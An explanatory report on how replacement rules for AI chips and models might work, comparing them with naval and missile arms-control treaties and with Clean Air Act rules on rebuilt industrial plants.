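# Replacement and retirement rules for AI chips and models

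## What a replacement rule for AI chips and models would do

A replacement rule lets owners start using something new only if they take something old out of use. Governments have written such rules for warships (famously in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922), missiles, factories and fishing boats. A replacement rule for artificial intelligence would apply either to computer chips or to models, the trained systems that run on them. A company would have to scrap or surrender a matching quantity of old chips to install a thousand new ones, or withdraw an earlier model to put a new one into service. No AI law or treaty appears to contain such a rule yet, so the evidence on whether one could work comes from draft agreements, research on how to verify compliance with them, and experience with the older rules.

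### Chips, training and models

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions in parallel. Engineers measure its speed in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) and the size of a job in FLOP (the total number of operations). People usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and they state the size of a data centre in "H100-equivalents" whatever chips it holds. "Compute" can mean either the stock of chips or the operations used for a job.

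A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. An automated process called training sets them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Developers begin with pre-training, one very large run in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Post-training is all later training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Inference is using the finished weights to answer questions or do work. The same chips can usually do all three kinds of work, so an inspector who counts chips learns little about what their owner does with them.

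Scher and colleagues list the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training. A single H100 at full speed would need about 128 years to do that much computation, while 2,000 H100s at half their rated speed would need about 47 days. Limiting someone's chips therefore limits how fast they can train, but only loosely limits how large a model they can eventually train.

Chips and models also differ in what it takes to give up an old one in exchange for a new one. Destroying a chip leaves its owner with one fewer, because a chip is a single physical object. Weights are a file that can be copied, so deleting them leaves the owner with one fewer model only if no copy survives elsewhere.

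### The five parts of the rule

A replacement rule starts from a baseline, the declared stock from which inspectors count later additions and retirements. If a company declares 100,000 H100-equivalents but leaves other chips off the list, inspectors won't count those chips, and the company can keep using them while it retires others. An owner who expects the rule can also inflate the baseline by buying nearly worthless old chips before the counting date, then retiring them later so that it can add new ones.

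The rule also has to specify which event triggers a retirement. For chips, it could be purchase, delivery, installation or first use. For models, it could be the start of training, the end of training, first use inside the company or release to the public. The choice matters more for models, because a developer can use a new system internally before any customer sees it, and a rule triggered by public release would miss that period. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed an early trigger for a different duty. He wants the law to require companies to complete a risk assessment before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

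The exchange ratio fixes how much old capacity the owner gives up for each unit of new. If a company with baseline $B$ installs $N$ units of new capacity at ratio $r$, it ends with

$$B + N - rN = B - (r-1)N.$$

If the ratio counts capacity, a company with a baseline of 100,000 units that adds 20,000 under a ratio of 1.5 must retire 30,000, which leaves it with 90,000. At a ratio of 1 the total stays level, and below 1 it grows. If the rule instead counts chips one for one, a company that replaces its whole stock with chips twice as fast doubles its capacity without breaking the rule.

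Retiring a chip can mean switching it off, selling it or destroying it. An owner can turn an idle chip back on, and a sale moves the chip to someone else, so the world's total falls only if the buyer has to retire something in turn. Retiring a model can mean withdrawing it from customers, ending its use inside the company too, or deleting the weights.

Compliance with a replacement rule would also have to be verified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses two ways to keep track of chips. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which they could start doing immediately if given access. Or the chips can carry a mechanism that attests to their location remotely. Both work best on chips that the inspectors already know about, but the problem may be the chips they don't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute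 Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every serious limit on AI development needs a verified inventory of compute, since developers could otherwise evade the limit by using chips that auditors cannot see. He had other kinds of limit in mind, but his argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a replacement rule, because an auditor who watches a chip being destroyed learns nothing about chips that were never listed.

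### Three different aims

The simplest aim of a replacement rule is to hold total computing power constant. Owners may modernise but not expand, so the replacement ratio is measured in capacity and set at 1 or above. AI capabilities could still grow because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data rapidly raise what a model can do at a given scale of training. Lifland also worries about a "software overhang". If a rule delays training runs but not software research, unused improvements accumulate, and progress may come in a burst when the runs go ahead. A freeze on chips that still allows smaller experiments could have the same effect. How much a replacement rule would slow AI depends on how much progress comes from hardware, because the rule would not limit other sources.

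A second use for the rule is to replace chips that nobody can monitor with chips that somebody can. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed design in which a guarantee processor on the device makes verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. If a government required this only of new chips, the installed stock would stay unmonitored, and an owner with something to hide would use the old machines. A replacement rule removes those machines. For this purpose the total stock may even rise, and a ratio below 1 could be a sensible incentive for owners to hand in old hardware early. Sham retirements would defeat this purpose, because a warehouse of supposedly dead chips is the kind of unmonitored capacity the swap was meant to remove.

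The rule could also limit how many powerful models are in use at once. The main reason to do this is that evaluators and security teams have limited attention, and each additional model needs testing and monitoring. This is the weakest of the aims if the worry is the total amount of work that AI does, because a company with a single model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

### Caps, bans and limits on use

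A plain cap sets a maximum and lets owners decide how to stay under it. A company at half its allowance can add chips without retiring any. Once it reaches the cap, it has to make room for every addition, so the cap then works much like a one-for-one replacement rule. The two differ in how the limit is set. Negotiators of a cap have to agree on a number, while a replacement rule limits each owner to whatever it had on the counting day. This avoids a dispute over the number but creates another, because whoever is ahead on that day stays ahead.

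A ban on training above a threshold applies to each training run, so an owner could double its stock of chips and still comply by training only smaller models. Under a replacement rule for chips, an owner could keep its total level and still devote all of it to one enormous run. Anyone who fears a particular model more than the general growth of the industry would want the ban.

Limits on use restrict what existing chips may do without changing how many there are. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Checking this takes far more access than counting chips does. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians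 Are* describes a possible system in which inspectors would work beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them, and examine both the hardware and the research projects. An inventory could be enough to enforce a replacement rule for chips, but under a rule for models, inspectors would have to know what the chips are running to tell whether a withdrawn model is still in use.

One of the limits that Lifland and colleagues propose is in tension with a replacement rule for models. It would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. If a replacement rule forced a developer to retire its old model on the day the new one arrived, the developer could have no model it could lawfully use for this research until the nine months were up. Anyone who wanted both rules would have to delay the old model's retirement.

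### Who could impose one, and the politics of late 2026

States could adopt a replacement rule by treaty, a government could enact one at home, and companies could pledge to follow one. In 2026 people debated all of these routes as "pacing", which Lifland and colleagues define as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, saying America had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026) noted that Amodei had conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

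The White House instead produced a voluntary accord, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, although its text states that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. None of the layers limits how many chips a company owns or how many models it runs, but a later rule could use an outside auditor with a standing right of entry.

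The treaty route, an exchange of old chips for new under mutual inspection, looks the most distant. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but its agenda is modest. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on sharing good practice in testing models before release and on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump said he opposed global regulation of the technology,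 while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Domestic law has somewhat better prospects, though not soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those margins fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, and notes that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders plans to revive a bill in January that would suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence.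 TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* adds that he and other lawmakers had earlier proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Such a moratorium alone would still let owners put faster chips in existing data centres, which a replacement rule would cover.

Pledges have moved fastest. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that includes speed limits on using AI to improve itself, but again rejected a stop or a pause. Common Dreams reports that a powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed pre-training of its next model by six weeks, into January 2027. Also on 30 November, OpenAI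 proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with each new threshold conditional on adequate safeguards, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. A company could comply with all these delays and conditions while keeping all its old models and chips and adding new ones.

### The closest existing texts

The closest text to a treaty for such a rule is a draft that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, published in November 2025. The draft is meant to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states and form the first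 Executive Council. The coalition would ban the largest training runs, restrict some research, locate the world's existing AI chips and track new ones as they leave the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. No government has adopted the draft. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist, and offer the draft as a goal to work towards.

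Of the five parts, the MIRI draft supplies the two that take the most inspection. Its search for existing chips would provide a baseline, and its monitored facilities would provide much of the proof. But the draft's summary of its terms does not make the arrival of a new chip depend on the retirement of an old one, so it has no exchange ratio and no event that triggers a retirement. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed US–China deal from 2026, comes close to supplying the same two parts. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that both countries would know where all the chips are, so neither could defect even if it wanted to. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in great detail how to make compute visible but never settles how the parties would decide anything. A replacement rule would settle one such decision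 in advance, namely who may add a chip and what they must give up for it.

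## How naval and missile treaties handled replacement

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 contains most of what a replacement rule needs. It lists the existing ships, specifies what can replace them and when, and sets out how to destroy the old ones, but it does not provide for inspectors. The missile agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed from 1972 onwards also had to address how far an owner can modify an old weapon before it becomes a new one, which the naval treaty had only partly settled.

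### The Washington Naval Treaty

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more battleships than they could comfortably afford. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan also made deep cuts. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) puts the tonnage given up at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. According to *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow 2022), British and Japanese leaders agreed largely because they expected to lose a building race against American shipyards.

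The main limits covered capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. A new warship counted as one if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a bore wider than 8 inches, unless it was an aircraft carrier, which had separate limits. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), lists every capital ship each of the five signatories could keep, with its tonnage. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, finished or not.

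| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Ceiling on replacement tonnage | Ceiling for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

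The replacement tables also name the ships to be scrapped. The American list has 15 old battleships and 13 unfinished hulls. The British list includes HMS *Dreadnought*, whose name had become the word for a modern battleship. Hoffman, a US Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, counts 66 vessels scrapped in all, most of them outmoded or incomplete.

The treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons each, and its ceilings on replacement tonnage allowed exactly 15 ships of that size each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. A government could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and could lay the new keel after 17. No government could lay down a new capital ship before November 1931, except for a few that the treaty specified. A navy that lost a ship by accident could replace it immediately.

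The tables set out the exchanges year by year. In 1934, for example, the United States was to complete two new battleships and scrap three, the *Florida*, the *Utah* and the *Wyoming*. The three scrapped ships totaled 69,650 tons and the two new ones could total at most 70,000, so tonnage would stay about the same while the number of ships fell by one. A government could change the order in which it scrapped its ships, but not the number due each year.

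Two earlier exchanges had quite different ratios. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each but had to scrap four old ones when they were completed, giving up 91,500 tons for at most 70,000. The United States could finish two ships already under construction but had to scrap two old ones, giving up 40,000 tons for 65,200. Britain's exchange ratio, meaning tons scrapped per ton added, was therefore about 1.3, and America's was about 0.6. Together, the exchanges narrowed the gap between the two fleets from about 80,000 tons to about 33,000. Negotiators over AI chips could also set different ratios where the baselines are unequal, although the side with the higher ratio would presumably want something in return.

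Retirement had two stages. The first was disabling the old ship, which had to begin by the day its successor was completed and end within six months. Disabling it meant removing or destroying its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and wireless, together with either the main engines or the conning tower and side armour. In the second stage, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target within 18 months of the successor's completion. If the new ship ran late, disabling still had to begin within four years after its keel was laid, so a navy could not keep an old ship indefinitely by leaving the new one almost finished.

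The treaty also prohibited turning a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, except by converting it to an aircraft carrier. No signatory could give or sell a warship to a foreign navy, so none could count a sale as a retirement. Each government had to tell the others which ships it was replacing, when it laid down and completed the new ones, and their displacement and main dimensions. For anything else, the signatories had to rely on what they could find out themselves.

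### Rebuilt battleships and unrestricted cruisers

An owner who can't buy a new ship has a strong reason to improve the old one. The treaty allowed reconstruction only to defend against air and submarine attack. A navy could add a bulge below the waterline to absorb torpedo blasts, or an armoured deck against bombs, as long as the changes added no more than 3,000 tons to the ship's displacement. It could not change the side armour, or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. France and Italy had wider permission, and Britain could finish work on the *Renown*.

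The allowance of 3,000 tons per ship came to 54,000 tons across the 18 capital ships that the United States kept for most of the 1920s, more than the weight of one and a half new battleships of the largest permitted size. The ceilings were for replacement tonnage, so these additions do not seem to have counted against them. The treaty defined capital ships, aircraft carriers and displacement, but not reconstruction. For instance, it neither listed new engines among the permitted changes nor specifically prohibited them.

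Hoffman reports that the US Navy modernised its battleships so extensively that Britain protested. He also found that after 1922 the navy's General Board ranked battleship modernisation first among its budget requests and new carriers last. This ranking shows where the navy wanted to spend its money, though not how much stronger the rebuilt ships were. The incentive to upgrade existing ships is still clear, and a rule that froze the number of AI chips but didn't restrict their memory, networking and software would create a similar one.

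The bigger loophole was that navies could build any number of warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, which fell outside the treaty's definition of a capital ship. By 1927, according to Hoffman, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States. Costlow cites the naval historian Sadao Asada, who found that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers to substitute for battleships. Navies had begun designing ships to the threshold, and the AI equivalent would be a chip built to fall just under the legal definition.

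The rule held for the ships it named but did little to restrain naval power as a whole. How badly this damaged the treaty depends on what one thinks it was for. Japan completed no new battleships during the planned ten-year pause in building them, which eventually lasted about 15 years. Arms Control Wonk therefore seems to go too far in calling the pause a fiction because competition moved into heavy cruisers and submarines. Hoffman, who favours naval arms control, and Costlow, who is much more sceptical of it, both accept that competition moved. Hoffman argues that American and British weakness in cruisers came from budget cuts that the treaty did not require, while Costlow thinks expectations of further treaties encouraged those cuts.

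Some of the money went into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in the next war. Hoffman credits the treaty with leading the United States to convert two hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A replacement rule can accidentally push an industry towards better technology, which should worry anyone who wants to slow AI down.

Ships were easier to count than to weigh. Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, nearly a third of the permitted maximum, and Hoffman puts *Lexington* and *Saratoga* 3,000 tons over their limit. The treaty defined displacement as the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped, with ammunition and provisions but without fuel or reserve boiler feed water, but each navy weighed its own ships. Japan laid the keel of the giant *Yamato* in 1937, after the treaties had expired,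 so the ship did not violate them, although it is often cited as a violation.

The Washington treaty's long schedule for exchanging old ships for new ones was hardly used. In 1930 the same powers signed another treaty in London. Article 1, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, suspended their right to begin building replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits ended two years later. The successor treaty of 1936, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, raised the age at which a capital ship counted as old from 20 years to 26. The Washington treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can scrap a large declared stock on a timetable, but rather weak evidence about what happens when they replace it continuously for decades.

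### SALT I: old launchers for submarine launchers

The 1972 Interim Agreement, one of the two main products of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), limited the number of launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building any more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618. They could add submarine launchers only by removing older launchers.

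A protocol to the *Interim Agreement on Certain Measures* (1972), hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, set the limits on submarine launchers. The United States started with 656 and could go up to 710, on no more than 44 modern submarines. The Soviet Union started with 740 and could go up to 950, on no more than 62. Each launcher above the starting level had to replace either a land launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. The United States could trade in 54 old ICBM launchers, as The Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains. Trading in all of them would leave it with 1,000 launchers on land and 710 at sea, the same total of 1,710 as before. The Soviet Union could make up to 210 exchanges.

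Each side could replace launchers one for one, regardless of quality. It could give up an obsolete missile site for a launcher on a modern submarine, which is much harder for an enemy to find. The total stayed level while the force improved, as when a company swaps old chips for the same number of faster ones. The 1964 cut-off date made it easy to decide which launchers were old enough to trade, because nobody had to estimate their remaining useful life.

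Dismantling had to start earlier than under the naval treaty, when the replacement submarine began its sea trials and before it was ready for service. The two sides left the detailed procedures and deadlines to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. Each side checked compliance with its own "national technical means", mostly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. Neither had to change its existing construction practices, but the American delegation stressed that these promises also applied to submarines during fitting out and berthing. Covered docks could leave compliance uncertain at those stages.

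The agreement allowed both sides to modernise missiles and launchers. It prohibited any significant increase in the dimensions of a silo, and an agreed interpretation put the limit at 10 to 15%. That leaves a surprising amount of room. If a side made a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper, its volume would grow by

$$1.15^2 \times 1.15 - 1 \approx 52\%.$$

The agreement also did not define a "heavy" missile, although it prohibited converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. The Soviet delegation would not accept a common definition. The Americans declared unilaterally that they would consider any missile heavy if it was much larger in volume than the largest existing light missile. This declaration indicated what they would object to, but it was not binding on either side.

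### SALT II: when a missile counted as new

In the second agreement, signed in 1979, negotiators tried to fix both problems with numbers and to define when a modified machine counts as a new one. The US Senate never approved the agreement. The text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), limits growth in a silo's internal volume to 32%, which is about what results from a 15% increase in diameter alone, since $1.15^2 \approx 1.32$. Each side could use the allowance on width, depth or both.

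The 32% limit applied to the silo's original volume, as of 26 May 1972 or the day it became operational, if that was later. Without a fixed starting point, an owner could enlarge a silo, declare the result its normal size, and enlarge it again. Any percentage test without a fixed starting point has the same problem. Ten successive increases of 5%, each measured against the previous version, add up to 63%.

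For missiles, each side promised not to test or deploy any new type of ICBM, with one exception: it could introduce one new type of light missile. A type was new if it differed from every type tested by 1 May 1979 in any one of these ways:

- the number of stages;
- the propellant of any stage, liquid or solid;
- the length, the largest diameter, the launch weight or the throw-weight, by more than 5%.

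Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys. The definition did not mention accuracy, so a side could fit a much better guidance system and the missile would remain the same type if its size and weights stayed within the margins. The negotiators chose properties that the other side had some hope of measuring, and accepted that the definition would not cover some important improvements.

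The one permitted new type needed a different procedure because engineers change a design during testing. The number of stages and the type of propellant had to stay as they were at the first launch. The missile's measurements were set after the 25th launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first, and could then vary by no more than 5%. The rules included allowances for missiles that carried fewer warheads or less fuel, so that an ordinary reduction in load did not create a new type.

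The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how this test applied to the Soviet SS-25. The Soviet Union treated another missile, the SS-24, as its one new type and described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13, which dated from the 1960s. The Reagan administration charged that the SS-25 was a second new type and therefore a violation. The SS-25 and SS-13 both had three solid-fuel stages, and much of the argument was about whether their throw-weights differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight was probably the hardest of the listed measurements to settle, because a rival has to work it out from flight data, whereas a missile's length is visible in a photograph. The definition of throw-weight also included "appropriate devices" for targeting a single warhead, so the answer could depend on which parts of an old missile one counted. A narrow margin is of limited use if the two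 sides do not agree on the measurement of the old item.

SALT II also contains several less famous rules that would carry over well. If one launcher of a type had launched an ICBM, all launchers of that type counted, so the inspecting side did not have to examine each one. A country could exempt an aircraft that resembled a heavy bomber but did another job by giving it visible differences that showed it could not do the bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 tanker aircraft in this way. The limits also applied to weapons in storage, in reserve, mothballed or under repair until the owner had destroyed or dismantled them under agreed procedures. A chip rule would need a very similar provision.

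### START I: destroying what has been retired

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 required each side to cut its arsenal to at most 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It prohibited new types of heavy missile but allowed new types of lighter missile within those limits.

The treaty's test for a new type again compared a missile with those already declared, by stages, propellant, weight, length and diameter. But an increase in throw-weight no longer sufficed unless the length of the first stage also changed. In a case like the SS-25, this would have given the two sides a visible feature to argue about. The treaty also had rules against understating what a new missile could carry. Under the U.S. State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol*, the figure for a new ICBM had to be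 at least the greatest calculated weight it could deliver over 11,000 kilometres (9,500 for a submarine-launched missile), so flying it with a light load would not lower the figure. The first seven test flights did not count unless their throw-weight exceeded that of later flights by more than 20% or 250 kilograms, whichever was less.

The rules for retiring old weapons were equally exact. The *Conversion or Elimination Protocol*, in the copy held by the Federation of American Scientists, set separate procedures for silos, mobile launchers, submarine launchers and bombers. It covered mobile missiles as well as their launchers, since a missile that does not need a silo can be anywhere. The owner had to finish eliminating a silo within 180 days of starting. The remains had to stay visible to satellites during the work and for 90 days afterward before the owner could fill the hole with earth.

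The American government's commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*, describes a gap in the procedure for eliminating bombers. The procedure did not cover aircraft without a tail section, so a bomber already missing its tail could not be eliminated until a joint commission agreed how. Agreed procedures are meant to let the other side know what it will see. Without one, it might not be able to tell whether a half-dismantled aircraft was being retired or repaired.

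Retiring a weapon did not remove it from the treaty count. When New START took effect in 2011, 39 American B-52G bombers that had already left service still counted as deployed. Officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they planned to cut the tail section from each fuselage to remove the bombers from the total. The approach generally worked well under the earlier START I treaty. By 1996, with five years still to go, the United States had made 99% of its required cuts in missiles and bombers and the former Soviet states had made 82%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*.

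### Why these rules were checkable, and how AI chips compare

The treaties covered small numbers of very large objects. The Washington negotiators could list every American battleship in 18 lines, and SALT I gave the United States 54 launchers to trade. For START I, the U.S. State Department's *Annex 12 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the American Peacekeeper missile as 8.2 metres long and 2.2 metres across, so inspectors could skip any space too small to hold one. An AI chip can be carried in one hand, and one data centre may hold tens of thousands that look alike. A company with 100,000 chips could lose track of 1,000 by accident, while a navy would notice if even one battleship in a hundred went missing.

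Data centres resemble missile silos much more closely than the chips inside them do. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places large AI computing sites between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The sites are industrial installations that need power, cooling and networking, and their chips come from a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence and the military, so an inspector who learns what it is doing may also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Daley is discussing limits on training runs, but a rival would learn from even a plain inventory of chips how much computing power a country can mobilise.

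A manufacturer sells large numbers of one chip design with the same rated speed, so a regulator could treat every chip of a listed design alike, as SALT II treated launchers. In this respect chips may be easier to regulate than warships, each of which had its own displacement. But rated speed, like a missile's length, leaves out much of what matters to the owner. Better software can get more work from an unchanged chip, and neither a satellite nor a visiting inspector would see a difference on the outside.

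The comparison is weakest on speed of replacement. A battleship had a treaty life of 20 years and took about three to build, so rivals had time to notice a new ship being built, protest and respond. Owners replace AI chips every few years and can install them in weeks. The naval timetable, which allowed six months to disable an old ship and 18 to scrap it, would let an owner run old and new chips together for a large part of the old chips' useful lives. A chip rule would need deadlines of days or weeks, or would have to require owners to retire old chips before installing new ones.

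A chip is easy to destroy, but its destruction is harder to prove than a silo's. A crushed chip leaves no hole for a satellite to photograph for 90 days, so a rule would depend on witnesses or on destruction certificates traceable to particular chips. Models are even less like missiles. A file of weights has no diameter or launch weight to measure, so AI laws usually measure the amount of computation used to train the model instead.

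## How industrial rules handle replacement

Power stations, steel mills and fishing boats are a closer comparison for AI chips than warships and missiles are. Governments negotiated the limits on weapons they owned themselves, but companies own most AI chips, and a domestic replacement rule would bind owners who did not write it and who lose money whenever it stops them from expanding. The United States, China and the European Union all regulate large numbers of these plants and boats, and in each case some owners have ended up with more working capacity than the rule seemed to allow.

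### When a rebuilt plant counts as new

The US Clean Air Act sets stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, so for half a century officials have had to decide how much an owner can change an old plant before it counts as new. The Act does not generally require anyone to close an old plant before opening a new one.

*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) explains that amendments passed in 1977 created New Source Review, a permit process that in effect required large new coal-fired boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them.

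The Act defines a modification as any physical change, or change in the method of operation, that increases emissions. A separate test for "reconstruction" can bring an old plant under the federal emission standards for new ones even if its emissions stay level or fall. For work to count as reconstruction, eCFR's *§ 60.15 Reconstruction* requires that the new parts cost more than 50% of what a comparable, entirely new facility would cost, and that it be feasible for the plant to meet the new standards. An owner planning to exceed 50% must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 60 days before work starts, and the EPA then has 30 days to decide whether the work is reconstruction. Exceeding 50% does not automatically make it so, because the EPA also considers how long the rebuilt plant will last compared with a new one and how much the replaced parts contribute to emissions.

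An owner could try to stay below 50% by splitting one large rebuild into several small ones. For one category of plant, the EPA adds up all continuous replacement programmes begun within any two-year period, according to CustomsMobile's *What do the terms associated with reconstruction mean for this subpart?* This rule covers a rebuild split over 18 months, but an owner could still avoid it by waiting longer between programmes. Three programmes begun 25 months apart, each costing 40% of a new plant, would total 120% without any two being counted together.

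The calculation can also leave out parts that wear out quickly. eCFR's *§ 60.506 Reconstruction* excludes items such as pump seals and gaskets from both the cost of the new parts and the cost of a new facility, so routinely replacing them doesn't count toward the owner's limit on replacement costs.

In areas that fail federal air-quality standards, the Clean Air Act comes closer to a true replacement rule, because the owner of a new plant has to offset its emissions with cuts elsewhere. EPA guidance from July 2026 would let authorities issue the plant's permit before the owner has secured those cuts, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026). The plant still could not operate until the cuts were in place.

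### The fight over routine maintenance

Every plant needs repairs, so the EPA has long excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement from the definition of a modification. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) keeps such work subject to the reconstruction test, so a large enough job can still make a plant count as new. For decades the agency decided what was routine case by case, based on the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. The EPA list of these decisions includes two proposals that are hard to classify, one to replace and reconfigure the high-pressure sections of two steam turbines and one to replace all the tubes in one part of a paper mill's boiler.

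In 2003 the agency tried to replace this judgement with a cost threshold. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Non-Attainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2003) let an owner swap parts for identical or equivalent ones without a new permit if the new parts cost no more than 20% of the unit's replacement value. The work could not change the unit's basic design or push it over its legal emission limits, but total pollution could still rise. For example, a worn boiler that often breaks down will run for more hours after a repair, so it will emit more over the year even if it emits no more per hour.

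New York and other challengers sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down on 17 March 2006. The court's opinion, reprinted in EPA's *Appendix to the Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, relied largely on the word "any". The statute covered "any physical change" that increases emissions, so EPA could not exempt some of those changes because they were cheap, though it could still ignore trivial ones. The ruling was about the wording of one statute, so it is not evidence against percentage tests in general.

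The 50% test is still in force. Legislators drafting a chip rule could write a 20% allowance into the law itself, but they would need to add a running total because the court's three conditions do not include one.

The definition is still in dispute. National Law Review reports that a House committee has approved a bill to change when a modification triggers review. In September 2025 the EPA dropped a policy that treated some long-idle plants as new when they restarted. Owners can now generally restart them without a new-source permit, unless they make a major modification at the same time. If a replacement rule took the same approach, owners could keep switched-off machines in reserve indefinitely.

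### Whether the exemption kept old plants running

In 1977 lawmakers expected the exempt boilers to close after ordinary working lives of about 30 years. Bialek and colleagues found that over 40% of the coal boilers active that year were still running in 2018. This alone doesn't show that the exemption kept them open, since they might have stayed open without it.

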